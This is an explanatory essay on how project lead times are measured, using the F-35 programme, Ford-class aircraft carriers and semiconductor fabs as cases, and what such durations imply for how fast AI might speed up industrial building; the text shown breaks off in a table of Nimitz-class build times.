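# How long complex technology projects take: the F-35, aircraft carriers and chip factories, and what they imply for industry built by AI

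## What a lead time measures

A project's lead time is the calendar time between a stated start event and a stated end event. Governments and companies record lead times for weapons, ships and factories, and these records bear on how quickly AI could add industrial capacity. Three cases give an idea of the range. The dates for the F-35, an American stealth fighter, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* come from two Congressional Research Service reports, *F-35 Lightning II* (2024) and *Navy Ford (CVN-78) Class Aircraft Carrier Program* (2025). For semiconductor factories, known as fabs, *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) gives the average lead time of about 635 projects on new sites around the world.

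| Project | Clock starts | Clock stops | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-35 fighter | Development contract, October 2001 | Approval for full-rate production, March 2024 | 22.4 |
| Carrier *Gerald R. Ford* | Procurement of the ship, fiscal year 2008 | Initial operational capability, December 2021 | 13–14 |
| Average new fab, 1990–2020 | Start of construction | Start of production | 1.9 |

These figures are not directly comparable because they cover different stages of a project. The F-35 figure includes the design and testing of a new aircraft, and by the time that period ended, Lockheed Martin had built more than 990 jets. The Ford figure leaves out seven years in which Congress was paying for parts of the ship in advance. VerWey's figure starts when construction starts, so it excludes permits and everything else that comes before.

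The same aircraft can also have several lead times, depending on where the count starts and ends. TWZ's news article *F-35 Cleared For Full-Rate Production 17 Years After Its First Flight* counts almost 23 years from the contract to approval for full-rate production. Ending the count at the first flight would cut that to five or six years. Keeping the article's endpoint but starting in November 1996, when the Pentagon picked two companies to build competing demonstrators, would give 27 years.

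### The stages of a project

Most large projects go through roughly the same stages. The table lists them, with invented durations, for a hypothetical factory that makes a new kind of battery cell.

| Stage | What happens | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Concept study | Engineers compare products, sites and costs | 18 |
| Programme start | The owner formally commits to one option | (a date) |
| Detailed design | Engineers specify every part of the plant and the process | 24 |
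| Permits | Authorities rule on land, water and emissions | 12 |
| Construction | Builders put up the shell and the utilities | 18 |
| Equipment installation | Crews place and connect the machines | 12 |
| Testing | Staff run the lines and fix what fails | 6 |
| First operation | The plant makes its first saleable cells | (a date) |
| Ramp | Staff raise output, and the share of good cells, to the planned level | 18 |

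This factory takes three years to reach first operation from the start of construction, or six from programme start. It takes nine years from the first study to full output. All three figures are correct, and a newspaper could print any of them as the time it takes to build a battery factory.

VerWey's fab average is a lead time of the three-year kind, while American defence statistics use the six-year kind. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress, and its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) defines "cycle time" as the months from programme start to initial operational capability, or IOC. IOC usually means that some units have received the system in a minimum useful form and can operate and maintain it. The F-35's lead time in the first table ends instead at full-rate production, an official approval that can come years after an air force starts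 flying the jet. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2024) describes it as the point at which a programme has demonstrated acceptable performance and reliability. Lockheed Martin's *F-35 Program Achieves Milestone C and Full Rate Production* also lists working support systems and control of the manufacturing process.

Even official milestones don't fit every project exactly. In Tate (2016), *Acquisition Cycle Time*, David Tate of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, counts most programmes from the formal decision to begin development or just before it, but counts some from an earlier date. Where a programme has no IOC, he substitutes a date such as when the first unit received its equipment. For ships, GAO treats the award of the detailed design contract as roughly equivalent to the start of development. IOC can also be declared before all the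 required equipment has been delivered. The US Air Force declared IOC for its KC-46A tanker aircraft in October 2024, but in 2026 Boeing still had not supplied the full package that the programme required: 18 aircraft, nine sets of wing refuelling pods and two spare engines.

The stages also don't stay in order. On the F-35, production ran alongside development and testing for years, a practice known as concurrency. The Ford is scheduled to finish operational testing in February 2028, more than ten years after delivery and well after its second deployment began. Adding up the lengths of overlapping stages overstates the total time.

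### Duration and delay

A project can take a very long time and still be on schedule. Its duration can be measured without a plan, but delay is the gap between the date something happens and the planned date. The planned date normally comes from the baseline schedule, which GAO's *Ten Best Practices* describes as the target against which a programme measures its progress.

Two sister ships of the Ford make the point. When the Navy procured the *John F. Kennedy* in fiscal year 2013, it expected delivery in September 2022. According to the Congressional Research Service, its budget for fiscal year 2026 gives March 2027, which is 54 months late. The *Doris Miller* has been under contract since January 2019 for delivery in February 2032. That is thirteen years, and the date has not moved, so on paper the ship has no delay whatsoever. (Some scepticism is in order. GAO found several weapon programmes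 that held their final date steady while the tests and reviews leading up to it slipped.)

Rosenberg (2024), writing for the defence publisher Janes, reports that the F-35's full-rate production decision came nearly a decade later than first projected. Without that delay, the programme would still have taken more than twelve years from contract to approval, over half the time it took.

The length of a delay also depends on the milestone used to measure it. The new Columbia class of ballistic missile submarines is six months behind schedule for initial operational capability (IOC), while the programme estimates that the first submarine is at least 18 months behind its contracted delivery date.

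And it depends heavily on what somebody promised. Tate points out that the first schedule of a defence programme is often a constraint imposed from outside, with little regard to how long similar work has taken. The US Army fixed the delivery date of the first production model of its Ground Combat Vehicle before anyone had identified a design concept. To measure this, Tate compared each programme's forecast with the average for systems of the same type:

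optimism = (average cycle time − forecast cycle time) ÷ average cycle time

A forecast of six years where the average is eight is optimistic by (8 − 6) ÷ 8, or 25%. Programmes with more optimistic forecasts slipped more, and their percentage slip exceeded their percentage optimism. Tate suspects a deeper problem or some cascading effect. But part of the excess may be arithmetic. A programme forecast at six years that takes the average eight has grown by 33%, because growth is measured against the six-year forecast and optimism against the eight-year average.

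In its work on defence acquisition, the Washington think tank CSIS reports cycle time separately from the percentage growth in cycle time. GAO's headline figure for 2026, an average of just over 12 years to deliver a capability, is a duration. Estimating AI's effect on building also requires durations, because a delay figure depends on both the difficulty of the work and the quality of the forecast.

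### New designs and copies

A project can skip stages that somebody has already completed. Tate's list of what the Pentagon can get quickly begins with products that already exist, such as the mine-resistant trucks known as MRAPs. An Army review he cites advised planners to allow 6 to 11 years between the decision to pursue a genuinely new system and the decision to produce it, even if the system uses only proven technology, and 8 to 14 years for a revolutionary system.

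Adapting an existing design can take more work than planned. The US Navy based its Constellation-class frigate on an Italian design and expected to make limited changes, but it made many. GAO reports that in September 2025, more than three years after construction began, the ship's functional design was still only 87% complete, and the shipbuilder's estimate of its weight had grown by over 1,100 metric tons. In November 2025 the Secretary of the Navy cut the class from 20 ships to two. The planned replacement is based on a Coast Guard cutter, and officials say they will leave the hull unchanged this time.

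This distinction explains some of the gap in the first table between the F-35's 22 years and the fab's two. Companies building a new fab install machines that other companies have already developed. The Dutch firm ASML, for example, ships one of its most advanced lithography systems, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, as a finished product in 40 freight containers. VerWey's 682 days don't include the years ASML spent inventing that machine, whereas the F-35's 22 years include the development of the aircraft's engine.

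### One unit and many

Shipyards that spend years on each vessel can still deliver several a year if they work on enough of them side by side. When output is steady, the relation is simple:

deliveries per year = units under construction ÷ years per unit

In early 2026 American yards had 12 Arleigh Burke destroyers in production. If each took six years (a round number for illustration), the yards would deliver two a year. With twice the docks, workers and suppliers, they would deliver four a year, and each destroyer would still take six years.

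So a long lead time is a poor guide to the rate of output. In 2023, before the F-35 programme was approved for full-rate production, Lockheed Martin delivered 98 of the aircraft and was aiming for 156 a year. Carriers are finished far less often, because only one American shipyard can build them. Some observers want that yard to start one every four years. If each took twelve years, the yard would have three in progress at any time and would finish one every four years.

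The lead time determines when the first unit of something new is finished, and doing more work in parallel does not make that unit arrive sooner. The time needed to build a thousand more of something that already exists depends mostly on the production rate and how quickly the builder can add production lines.

### Base rates, reference classes and the critical path

A base rate is how often something has happened, or how long it has taken, in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. In the example of Tate's formula, the eight-year average is a base rate, and the programmes of the same type are its reference class.

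An average lead time depends on which projects it includes. VerWey counted only fabs on new sites, so his average excludes extensions to existing fabs. GAO's 12-year average leaves out six programmes that have yet to set a new IOC date, most of them because of extensive delays. Averages also tend to omit cancelled programmes. According to Tate, the US Marine Corps had been trying to buy a fast, long-range amphibious troop carrier since 1995, through a series of programmes, and in 2016 did not expect to field one before 2025, thirty years after it began. A table of completed programmes would show only the last attempt, measured from its own start date.

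The critical path is a project's longest chain of dependent steps, and according to GAO it determines the earliest date a programme can finish. Steps off the path have slack, meaning they can slip by some amount before the finish date moves. Speeding up a task may therefore not speed up the project.

In the battery factory example, permits and construction together take 30 months after the design is complete. Suppose the owner orders the coating machines on the day the design is finished, and the supplier needs 24 months to deliver them. The machines then have six months of slack. If a better builder and a quicker permit office cut the 30 months to 15, the factory opens only six months earlier, because the building is finished before the machines arrive. The order for the machines has become the critical path.

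The path can also move over the decades. Historically, Tate writes, it ran mostly through the hardware of a weapon system. He argues that software may now set the minimum time for many programmes, and says that almost every function of the F-35 runs through software. His evidence is suggestive at best. A standard tool for estimating software effort, with its inputs set a little above average difficulty, produced a curve just below the actual cycle times of recent programmes. If he is right, though, faster programming would shorten such projects in a way it would not have forty years ago.

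The concept study and the detailed design take up 42 of the battery factory's 108 months. If machines could do that work instantly, the total would fall from nine years to five and a half, but the three years from the start of construction to first operation would not change. The question about AI is therefore which recorded durations would shrink if machines could do the design work, and which would shrink only once machines could do the physical work too. Some might not shrink even then, because they are spent waiting, for example for a permit or a test result.

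## The F-35 programme record

The F-35 is a good case for distinguishing these kinds of time because auditors recorded its schedule as the programme progressed. GAO's *Tactical Aircraft* (2005), the first in a series of yearly reviews, gives the timetable as officials estimated it in 1996, 2001 and 2004. Comparing those estimates with the actual dates shows when most of the delays happened and, in many cases, why.

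In the early 1990s the US Marine Corps was developing a replacement for the Harrier, a jet that can land vertically, while the Air Force and Navy had a separate programme. In 1994 Congress ordered the programmes to merge to avoid the cost of three separate designs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) Program* (2018). The merged programme was to produce three versions of one fighter: the F-35A for ordinary runways, the F-35B for short take-offs and vertical landings, and the F-35C for aircraft carriers.

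| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1994 | Congress orders the merger |
| November 1996 | Boeing and Lockheed Martin win contracts to build and fly two demonstrators each |
| October 2001 | Lockheed Martin wins the competition and development starts |
| 2006 | First flight; production starts |
| February 2010 | The Pentagon restructures the programme |
| March 2012 | The Pentagon adopts a new cost and schedule baseline |
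| 2015 | The Marine Corps declares IOC |
| 2016 | The Air Force declares IOC |
| December 2018 | Operational testing starts |
| 2019 | The Navy declares IOC |
| September 2023 | Operational testing ends |
| 12 March 2024 | The Pentagon approves full-rate production |

These dates give the following lead times.

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Merger, 1994 | Full-rate approval, 2024 | about 30 |
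| Competition contracts, 1996 | Full-rate approval, 2024 | 27.3 |
| Development contract, 2001 | Full-rate approval, 2024 | 22.4 |
| Start of production, 2006 | Full-rate approval, 2024 | about 18 |
| Development contract, 2001 | Navy IOC, 2019 | about 17 |
| Development contract, 2001 | Marine Corps IOC, 2015 | about 14 |

### The plan and the outcome

The next table compares the three estimates in GAO's 2005 report with what happened. A range for IOC means the services expected to reach it in different years.

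| Milestone | 1996 estimate | 2001 estimate | 2004 estimate | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of development | 2001 | 2001 | 2001 | 2001 |
| Start of production | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2006 |
| IOC | 2010 | 2010–12 | 2012–13 | 2015–19 |
| Full-rate production | 2009 | 2012 | 2013 | 2024 |

Production started roughly when planned, though the exact year depends on what counts as a start. In 2005 the Pentagon intended to pay for slow-to-make parts in 2006 and begin low-rate production in 2007. Everything after the start of production slipped by years, so Lockheed Martin spent much longer than intended building aircraft whose design was unfinished. The 1996 estimate put full-rate production a year before IOC, but it came nine years after the Marines declared IOC and five years after the Navy did.

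Full-rate production was approved 11 to 12 years later than estimated in 2001. Rosenberg reported a shorter delay of "nearly a decade," probably because he counted from a later schedule. Measured against the 2001 estimate, the delay makes up about half of the 22.4 years.

### Where the years went

Measured from the original 1996 estimate, the full-rate decision slipped by about 15 years. They divide roughly as follows.

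| Period | Years | What took the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 to 2012 | 3 | Extra development time, added before the 2001 contract |
| 2012 to 2013 | 1 | Redesign to reduce weight |
| 2013 to December 2018 | 5–6 | Unfinished development and flight testing |
| December 2018 to September 2023 | 4.8 | Operational testing, including a long wait for a simulator |
| September 2023 to March 2024 | 0.5 | Test report and decision |

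This only divides up the calendar time. Some operational testing would have been necessary anyway, and problems from one period often caused delays in a later one.

The F-35programme's first 36 months of delay came before development began. GAO found that planners had added them to the schedule by October 2001, mainly to give engineers more time to mature the mission systems, meaning the aircraft's sensors, computers and displays.

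The weight problem surfaced about a year and a half into development, when a design review showed that the aircraft was too heavy to meet some of its main performance requirements. It was worst on the F-35B, which has to be light enough to rise vertically but needs a lift fan that adds weight. GAO put the unexpected design work at about 18 months and $4.9 billion. The full-rate production date slipped by only a year in the 2004 estimate, but the critical design reviews, at which engineers check the detailed design, slipped by 16 to 22 months. The Congressional Research Service wrote in its 2024 report that problems with the F-35B slowed the whole programme by three years, which presumably includes GAO's 18 months.

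The F-35A has no lift fan, but it also had to wait for the redesign, because combining three aircraft in one programme tied the schedule to the hardest of them. The Pentagon had expected a joint programme to cut development costs by about 40%, but by 2005 cost growth had erased nearly all of that saving. The programme also required the three versions to have 70% to 90% in common, and they ended up well short of that. It is impossible to know whether three separate programmes would have been faster. Each would have needed its own engineers, test aircraft and budget, and the F-35B, despite its problems, was the first version to enter service.

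The delay caused by software is harder to measure in months, because it overlapped with the redesign. In 2005 the programme expected to need 17 million lines of code, and its teams were finding that they had underestimated the complexity of the work and overestimated their own efficiency. Officials were already discussing which functions to postpone. They were also worried about the flight test programme, which allowed seven years for 10,000 hours of flying. That is about 27 hours a week across all the test aircraft, so flying can't have filled most of the seven years. Preparing the aircraft, studying the results and fixing faults must have taken up much of the rest, and better software tools could speed up some of that work.

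### Building before testing was finished

In 2005 the Pentagon planned to build nearly 20% of its F-35 fleet before development ended, and to raise production spending from $100 million to about $1 billion a month over the same period. GAO warned that this would lead to expensive design changes on aircraft already on the production line. Many of the technologies had worked only in laboratories or ground tests when development began. The programme expected to release 35% of its engineering drawings by the critical design review, compared with GAO's benchmark of 90%.

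The overlap between production and testing was far larger than planned. In January 2018 the Pentagon's test office predicted that Lockheed Martin would have built more than 600 jets by the end of operational testing, but the company had built 990 by then.

GAO reported in September 2025 that testing, inspections and analysis had revealed parts that cracked or corroded early, or that needed replacing before the required 8,000 flight hours. The F-35s Lockheed Martin has delivered since 2018 have averaged about 40 major departures from the contract specification each. In March 2025, 475 of the 830 distinct departures on record were still open, some after 15 years. Programme officials blame most of them on concurrency, the overlap of development and production.

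GAO names concurrency and starting work on too little knowledge as the two major drivers of the programme's delays and cost growth. Their effects are difficult to separate, so it is hard to say how much delay concurrency caused. It also gave the services hundreds of usable aircraft years sooner, though with a long queue of repairs. If Lockheed Martin had waited for operational testing to end, and nothing else had changed, the first production jet would have arrived no earlier than late 2023.

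By 2010 the 2004 estimate was no longer credible. The Pentagon restructured the programme that February, and in March its cost per aircraft breached the limits in the Nunn-McCurdy law, which requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of large overruns. The new baseline of March 2012 raised the programme's estimated cost to nearly $396 billion, from $233 billion in 2001, and the Pentagon has revised the schedule four more times since then. In the restructuring, officials mostly updated the plan to reflect delays caused in earlier years, so counting it as a separate cause of delay would be misleading.

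### The simulator

By law and custom, a weapon goes through independent trials in realistic conditions before it enters full-rate production. The F-35's trials began in December 2018, with 873 known deficiencies unresolved. More than 60 of the tests needed the Joint Simulation Environment, a simulator in which pilots fly virtual missions, but it wasn't ready. Its development ran late, and a legal dispute over the rights to its underlying Lockheed Martin software was slow to resolve. Testing ended in September 2023, four years and nine months after it began. The Congressional Research Service treats the simulator as the main obstacle to the full-rate decision, though it doesn't account for all of the time testing took.

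This delay suggests that simulation doesn't necessarily make testing fast. GAO recommends that the programme make more use of digital models, which can replace some flights, but someone has to build each model and then prove that it behaves like the aircraft. The Pentagon's test director told Congress in April 2024 that engineers must calibrate such tools against open-air exercises. Engineers began installing the next version of the simulated F-35 in August 2024 and planned to have it approved for operational tests in early fiscal year 2027, more than two years later. Faster programming could shorten that work, but it wouldn't have settled the lawsuit.

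The delay had little effect on output. Lockheed Martin delivered jets throughout, and the pandemic probably slowed production more. In 2020 the company cut its planned deliveries from 141 to between 117 and 123. For estimates of manufacturing capacity, the last five of the 22.4 years can therefore be treated mostly as time spent obtaining an approval.

### Upgrades since 2023

The 2024 approval completed the development programme that began in 2001. By then the Pentagon was six years into a second programme, Block 4, which adds new weapons, radar improvements and other functions. Many of these depend on Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3), a set of new computers, memory and cockpit displays with the software to run them.

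Lockheed Martin was due to deliver the first TR-3 jets in 2023. In September 2025 GAO reported that combat-capable ones would arrive in 2026, about three years late. The supplier of the central processor had started with an immature design and delivered too few units, some of them faulty. A new set of sensors was still in testing. The software was unstable, and test pilots found that it didn't start up reliably. These problems arose before TR-3 had added much capability, because its early software was meant to do on the new computers what the old ones already did. The processor also depends on a microchip that has been at risk of going out of production since 2018, so a project this slow may have to replace its own parts before it is finished.

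Block 4 is running late and will deliver less than first planned. In 2018 the programme promised 66 new capabilities by 2026. By 2024 the completion date had moved to 2029, and it is now 2031 at the earliest, for a reduced package whose contents officials could not list when GAO asked in May 2025. They have moved some functions, including those that need a better engine, to later projects and dropped others. A review in 2024 concluded that many of the original capabilities would not reach the fleet until the mid-2030s, so the delay to Block 4 as first defined is longer than five years.

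The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has tracked the same trade-off in software for jets with the older computers. The figures below come from the office's March 2026 annual report and cover the last three versions.

| Version | Iterations planned | Iterations needed | Planned release | Actual release | Full content? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30R06 | 4 | 7 | April 2021 | September 2021 | Yes |
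| 30R07 | 3 | 8 | May 2022 | May 2022 | No |
| 30R08 | 3 | 13 or more | March 2023 | None by September 2025 | No |

Version 30R07 came out on time, but with some of its functions missing. Testers found 30R08 "predominantly unusable" for most of fiscal year 2025, and several of its faults were in functions that had worked in earlier versions. (Bloomberg Government's *F-35 Software Upgrades 'Stagnated' as Jets Fly Iran Missions* (2026) applied that phrase to TR-3. The test office used it for the older system, though it also judged the latest TR-3 software unsuitable for operational tests.)

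These delays support Tate's suggestion that software now sets the pace of many weapon programmes, but the F-35's software was itself held up by hardware and testing. An independent review found that the software teams would keep struggling until the hardware their code ran on was mature. Another review listed flight test capacity, laboratories, funding and unclear requirements among the reasons why Block 4 was late. The testers want eight fully equipped aircraft for each set of trials. They need twelve to have eight available, because some are always out of action, and funding and contract delays have made that hard to arrange. An AI that wrote flawless code would remove many of the extra iterations in the table, but the programme would still need the processors, and aircraft to test the code on.

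### Late deliveries

The Air Force stopped taking deliveries in July 2023 because the TR-3 upgrade was unfinished. Lockheed Martin kept building jets and parked them at its plants. A year later the Pentagon agreed to take them with reduced software that was adequate for training but not for combat, and to withhold about $5 million per jet. By May 2025 it had accepted 174 on those terms.

This explains much of the worst delivery record in recent years. Lockheed Martin delivered 110 aircraft in 2024, all of them late, by an average of 238 days, compared with 61 days in 2023. Many of the 110 had already been built and parked, so the average delay reflects software more than how quickly the factory can assemble a jet.

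Parts shortages did slow the factory. In February 2025 the final stage of the production line was short of more than 4,000 parts, twice the historical average, and Lockheed Martin had to store 52 jets until their parts arrived. One part that was persistently short was a wing flap that Lockheed makes itself. In 2024 Pratt & Whitney delivered all 123 of its engines late, by an average of 155 days. The engine delivery schedule still had some slack, and GAO found that the delays had not yet held up any aircraft.

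Officials put the F-35 production line's maximum output at 156 jets a year, and the programme's target was 153. Approval for full-rate production has not by itself brought output up to the full rate.

GAO's next review of production would have shown whether things had improved. GAO finished it in June 2026, but the Pentagon ruled that the whole text contained sensitive information and blocked its release. According to Pugliese (2026), in *Reports outline litany of F-35 problems, but is RCAF paying attention?*, this was the first time in 20 years of F-35 reports that the public got nothing. GAO did publish another F-35 report in November 2026, but it covered the Pentagon's oversight of spare parts. Some newer evidence points to progress on TR-3. Satam (2026), in *FRCE Delivers First F-35Bs with Technology Refresh-3 Upgrades*, reported that a Navy depot finished converting its first F-35Bs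 from the older computers in June 2026.

### What "in operation" means

All three services had declared the F-35 operational by 2019, and in March 2026 it was flying missions over Iran. But much of the fleet is unfit to fly on any given day. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) uses the mission capable rate, which is the share of time in which aircraft can fly and perform at least one of their missions, and the full mission capable rate, which is the share in which they can perform all of them. Both rates cover only aircraft held by operating units.

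| US fleet | Fiscal year 2021 | Fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | about 450 | more than 800 |
| Mission capable | 67% | 44% |
| Fully mission capable | 38% | 25% |

Multiplying the rates by the size of the fleet gives about 300 mission-capable jets in 2021 and about 350 in 2025. Both figures are rough and probably a little high, since some jets are always away at depots. Between those years the services received about 350 more aircraft, but the number that could fly a mission at any given time rose by perhaps 50.

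The TR-3 delay explains part of the drop. Air Force officials told GAO that readiness fell in 2025 partly because the programme had accepted new jets that could not perform missions due to software delays. Those jets had counted as late deliveries while they stood at the factory, but once the Pentagon accepted them, they lowered the readiness figures instead.

Scarce parts and corrosion account for much of the rest. The programme office blames years of buying aircraft ahead of spare parts and repair shops. Its recovery plan would cost an extra $13.7 billion through fiscal year 2031 and aims for a mission capable rate of 80% and a fully mission capable rate of 65% by 2030. GAO doubts that suppliers can make all the parts, partly because the same plants supply both the production line and the repair shops. An estimate of how fast somebody could build F-35s, or anything equally complicated,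 would be too optimistic if it left out the industry needed to supply spare parts and repairs.

### Was the F-35 unusually slow?

The F-35's delays can be dated with some confidence from twenty years of audits, and the early estimates are especially valuable because officials made them before they knew the outcome. But this record can't establish how long such a project normally takes, because the F-35 is unusual. It is the Pentagon's most expensive weapon programme and combines three aircraft in one, and so many people have studied it in large part because of its troubles.

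By one common measure, the F-35 was not much slower than the average major weapon programme. The Marines declared initial operational capability about 14 years after the development contract, compared with an average of just over 12 years in GAO's 2026 assessment. But GAO's 2005 report dated the programme's start to the competition contracts of November 1996, about 19 years before the Marines' declaration. Judging whether the F-35 was slow requires comparing it with a large set of programmes, all measured from the same kind of starting point.

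## Aircraft carrier construction records

Aircraft carriers allow a comparison of build times that the F-35 doesn't, because each ship has its own start and finish dates and the same yard, Newport News Shipbuilding in Virginia, has built every carrier the US Navy has bought since 1958. If repeating a design makes building faster, the later ships of a class should take less time than the first.

### The first ship of the Ford class

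The *Gerald R. Ford* is a lead ship, meaning the first ship built to a new design. Its class succeeds the Nimitz class, which the Navy designed in the 1960s. Most of the early dates below come from GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007), and many of the later ones come from the Congressional Research Service.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1993 | A Navy working group starts to study a new class |
| 2000 | The yard wins a design contract, and work on the propulsion system begins |
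| 2004 | The Pentagon approves the formal start of development |
| August 2005 | The yard cuts the first steel |
| Fiscal year 2008 | The Navy procures the ship |
| November 2009 | The yard lays the keel |
| November 2013 | Launch |
| May 2017 | Delivery |
| July 2017 | Commissioning: the ship formally enters service |
| December 2021 | The last weapons elevator is finished, and the ship reaches IOC |
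| October 2022 | First deployment |

The USS Gerald R. Ford took 17 to 18 years to go from the start of development to initial operational capability, well above GAO's 12-year average for major defense programs. Construction took 11.8 years from the first steel cutting to delivery, or 7.5 years from keel laying.

Measuring construction time from procurement leaves out a good deal of building. Francis (2015), in *Ford Class Aircraft Carrier*, told the Senate that by the time the Navy requested construction funding in 2007, it had already received $3.7 billion in advance and the yard had built 13% of the ship's structural units. The Navy also postponed the main construction contract twice, by a year each time, the second time to free money for other priorities.

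In 2007 the Navy expected delivery in September 2015, so the ship arrived 20 months late. That delay is short compared with the F-35's, but the ship still needed a lot of work when the yard delivered it.

### Developing the equipment while building the ship

The Navy first planned to introduce new technology gradually, over several carriers, but in 2002 the Pentagon decided to put it all on the first one. A U.S. Senate hearing in 2015 opened with a list of the resulting changes, including a new reactor plant, a new electrical system and a larger flight deck, but four other systems caused most of the trouble.

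| System | What it replaces | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Catapults | Steam catapults | A moving magnetic field accelerates aircraft to take-off speed |
| Arresting gear | Hydraulic machinery | Electric motors help to stop aircraft as they land |
| Dual band radar | Several separate radars | Two linked radars handle searches, air traffic control and the ship's defence |
| Weapons elevators | Elevators on cables | Electromagnetic motors lift bombs and missiles to the flight deck |

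The catapults, arresting gear and radar were supposed to pass tests on land before the yard needed to install them, but all three ran late. GAO warned in August 2007 that the Navy would probably have to choose between delaying the ship and delaying the tests. The Navy chose to delay the tests, and by 2015 they had slipped by years, while construction had slipped by a few months. To meet the installation dates, the Navy had some of the equipment manufactured before anyone had shown it was mature, according to GAO's *Ford-Class Carriers* (2013).

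This is concurrency, as on the F-35, but nobody had planned it. Francis calls it "latent concurrency" because it emerged from an optimistic schedule and Congress never debated it. Engineers were testing equipment aboard the ship while others were still testing the same designs on land. Late equipment also forced the yard to do work out of order, which takes more labour. The Navy had expected the ship to need 42.7 million hours of labour, but by 2015 the estimate was 49.9 million, or 17% more. Part of that increase was a forecasting error, because the Navy had assumed that the first ship of a new class would take less work than the last ship of the old one.

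The elevators took the longest, although auditors had worried more about other equipment. GAO's *Ford-Class Aircraft Carrier* (2014) listed the catapults, arresting gear and radar among the technologies that had caused the most difficulty. An elevator shaft runs up through the decks, and its doors have to seal off the weapons magazines. Janes reports that the elevators couldn't form adequate watertight fittings, so the yard delivered them in stages. Faults like this are hard to find before a shaft is inside a hull. The Navy had full-scale test sites on land for the catapults and arresting gear, but it hadn't built one for the elevators.

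A carrier can sail and launch aircraft without all its weapons elevators, so the Navy could accept USS Gerald R. Ford in 2017. But the ship needs all eleven to arm aircraft at the planned rate, and only seven were fully operational in August 2021, according to TWZ's *The Saga Of The Navy's Newest Carrier's Problem-Plagued Weapons Elevators*. The U.S. Navy's *Advanced Weapons Elevators Completed Aboard USS Gerald R. Ford (CVN 78)* (2021) reports that the crew received the last one on 22 December 2021, more than four and a half years after the ship was delivered.

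The equipment now works well enough for the ship to deploy. During a 262-day deployment, the catapults made 8,725 launches and the elevators 11,369 runs. But the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, says the major tests still to come include a live demonstration of how many flights the ship can sustain. If that test exposes a design fault, the Navy may have to correct it on several ships.

### The next three ships

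The yard hasn't formally delivered any of the three carriers that follow the *Ford*. The *John F. Kennedy* is the closest to delivery. Seapower's *Navy Conducts Preliminary Acceptance of Future USS John F. Kennedy* (2026) reports that the Navy took "preliminary acceptance" of the ship on 29 September 2026, when it was about 99% complete and four elevators were still in testing. The crew can train at sea while the yard finishes, and formal delivery should follow in spring 2027.

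The budget for fiscal year 2027, released in April 2026, moved delivery of the *Doris Miller* from February 2032 to February 2034.

| Ship | First steel | Construction contract | Delivery | Years from first steel | Years from contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gerald R. Ford* | August 2005 | September 2008 | May 2017 | 11.8 | 8.7 |
| *John F. Kennedy* | February 2011 | June 2015 | March 2027 (planned) | 16.1 | 11.8 |
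| *Enterprise* | August 2017 | January 2019 | March 2031 (planned) | 13.6 | 12.2 |
| *Doris Miller* | August 2021 | January 2019 | February 2034 (planned) | 12.5 | 15.1 |

Chomsky's *Future U.S. Navy aircraft carrier USS Doris Miller delayed to 2034* repeats build times from USNI News of about 16 years for the *Kennedy*, 12 for the *Enterprise* and 15 for the *Doris Miller*. These figures seem to use different starting points, since the *Kennedy*'s matches a count from first steel and the other two match a count from the contract.

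No later ship in the class is faster to build than the *Ford*, whether counted from the contract or from first steel. Counting from the contract, each ship takes longer than the one before. That measure is somewhat misleading for the *Doris Miller*, because the Navy bought it together with the *Enterprise* to save money, years before the yard could start on it. Counting from first steel, the times improve after the *Kennedy*, but the figures for the *Enterprise* and the *Doris Miller* are forecasts, and the Navy has already moved the *Enterprise*'s delivery date several times.

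The comparison also makes the *Ford* look quicker to build than it was, because it was delivered with most of its elevators unfinished. It took 16.4 years from first steel to the last working elevator, about as long as the *Kennedy* will have taken at delivery, though the Navy also did other things with the *Ford* in those years, including underwater shock trials in 2021. So the *Kennedy* may have been no slower to build, but there is little sign that it was faster.

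#### Kennedy: the same equipment again

The Navy blames the *Kennedy*'s most recent delay, 20 months, on certifying the arresting gear and finishing the elevators, both of which had already caused problems on the *Ford*. The yard says work on the *Kennedy* was too far along to benefit from many of the lessons learned on the *Ford*. It had cut the *Kennedy*'s first steel almost three years before the *Ford* was launched, and more than a decade before the *Ford*'s last elevator worked.

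The *Kennedy* isn't an exact copy either. It has a different radar, because the Navy dropped the dual band radar after more than ten years of development. GAO reports that the Navy also made other design changes during construction. Some of the added time before delivery came from a change of plan. In 2015 the Navy planned to accept the ship without much of its combat and communications equipment and install that later, but in 2020 it decided to do this work before delivery.

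#### Enterprise: late material

When the Navy procured the *Enterprise* in fiscal year 2018, it expected delivery in September 2027. That date has since slipped by three and a half years. The yard says large pieces of equipment arrived late, including some that belong low in the ship. Shipbuilders assemble a hull largely from the bottom up, so when a big machine is late, they have to leave the decks above its space open, work elsewhere and come back.

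All the late equipment has since arrived. The ship was more than half assembled in May 2026, according to Fabey's *HII cites aircraft carrier milestones as US Navy notes delays*.

#### Doris Miller: no room in the dock

To build faster, the yard renovated its dry dock so it could assemble two carriers there at once. The Maritime Executive's *USN's Third and Fourth Ford Supercarriers Face Further Construction Delays* (2026) reports that this would be the first time two supercarriers had shared the dock. But the plan depended on the *Enterprise* freeing space for the *Doris Miller* in time. A Navy official told Military Times (2026) that the *Enterprise* occupies the final assembly area, the only space a heavy-lift crane can reach. The *Doris Miller* needs the same area for its largest sections.

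Late deliveries for one ship have therefore contributed to a two-year delay on another. No other American yard can build nuclear-powered carriers, so the Navy can't move the work. Faster design or more welders would not have freed the space, though a second dock with its own crane might have. A builder that runs projects in parallel needs some spare space so that one late project doesn't delay the next.

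### The Nimitz class was faster

The yard has built carriers much more quickly than this. The table gives the time from keel to commissioning for all ten Nimitz-class ships.

| Ship | Keel laid | Commissioned | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nimitz* | 1968 | 1975 | 6.9 |
| *Dwight D. Eisenhower* | 1970 | 1977 | 7.2 |
| *Carl Vinson* | 1975 | 1982 | 6.4 |
| *Theodore Roosevelt* | 1981 | 1986 | 5.0 |
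| *Abraham Lincoln* | 1984 | 1989 | 5.0 |
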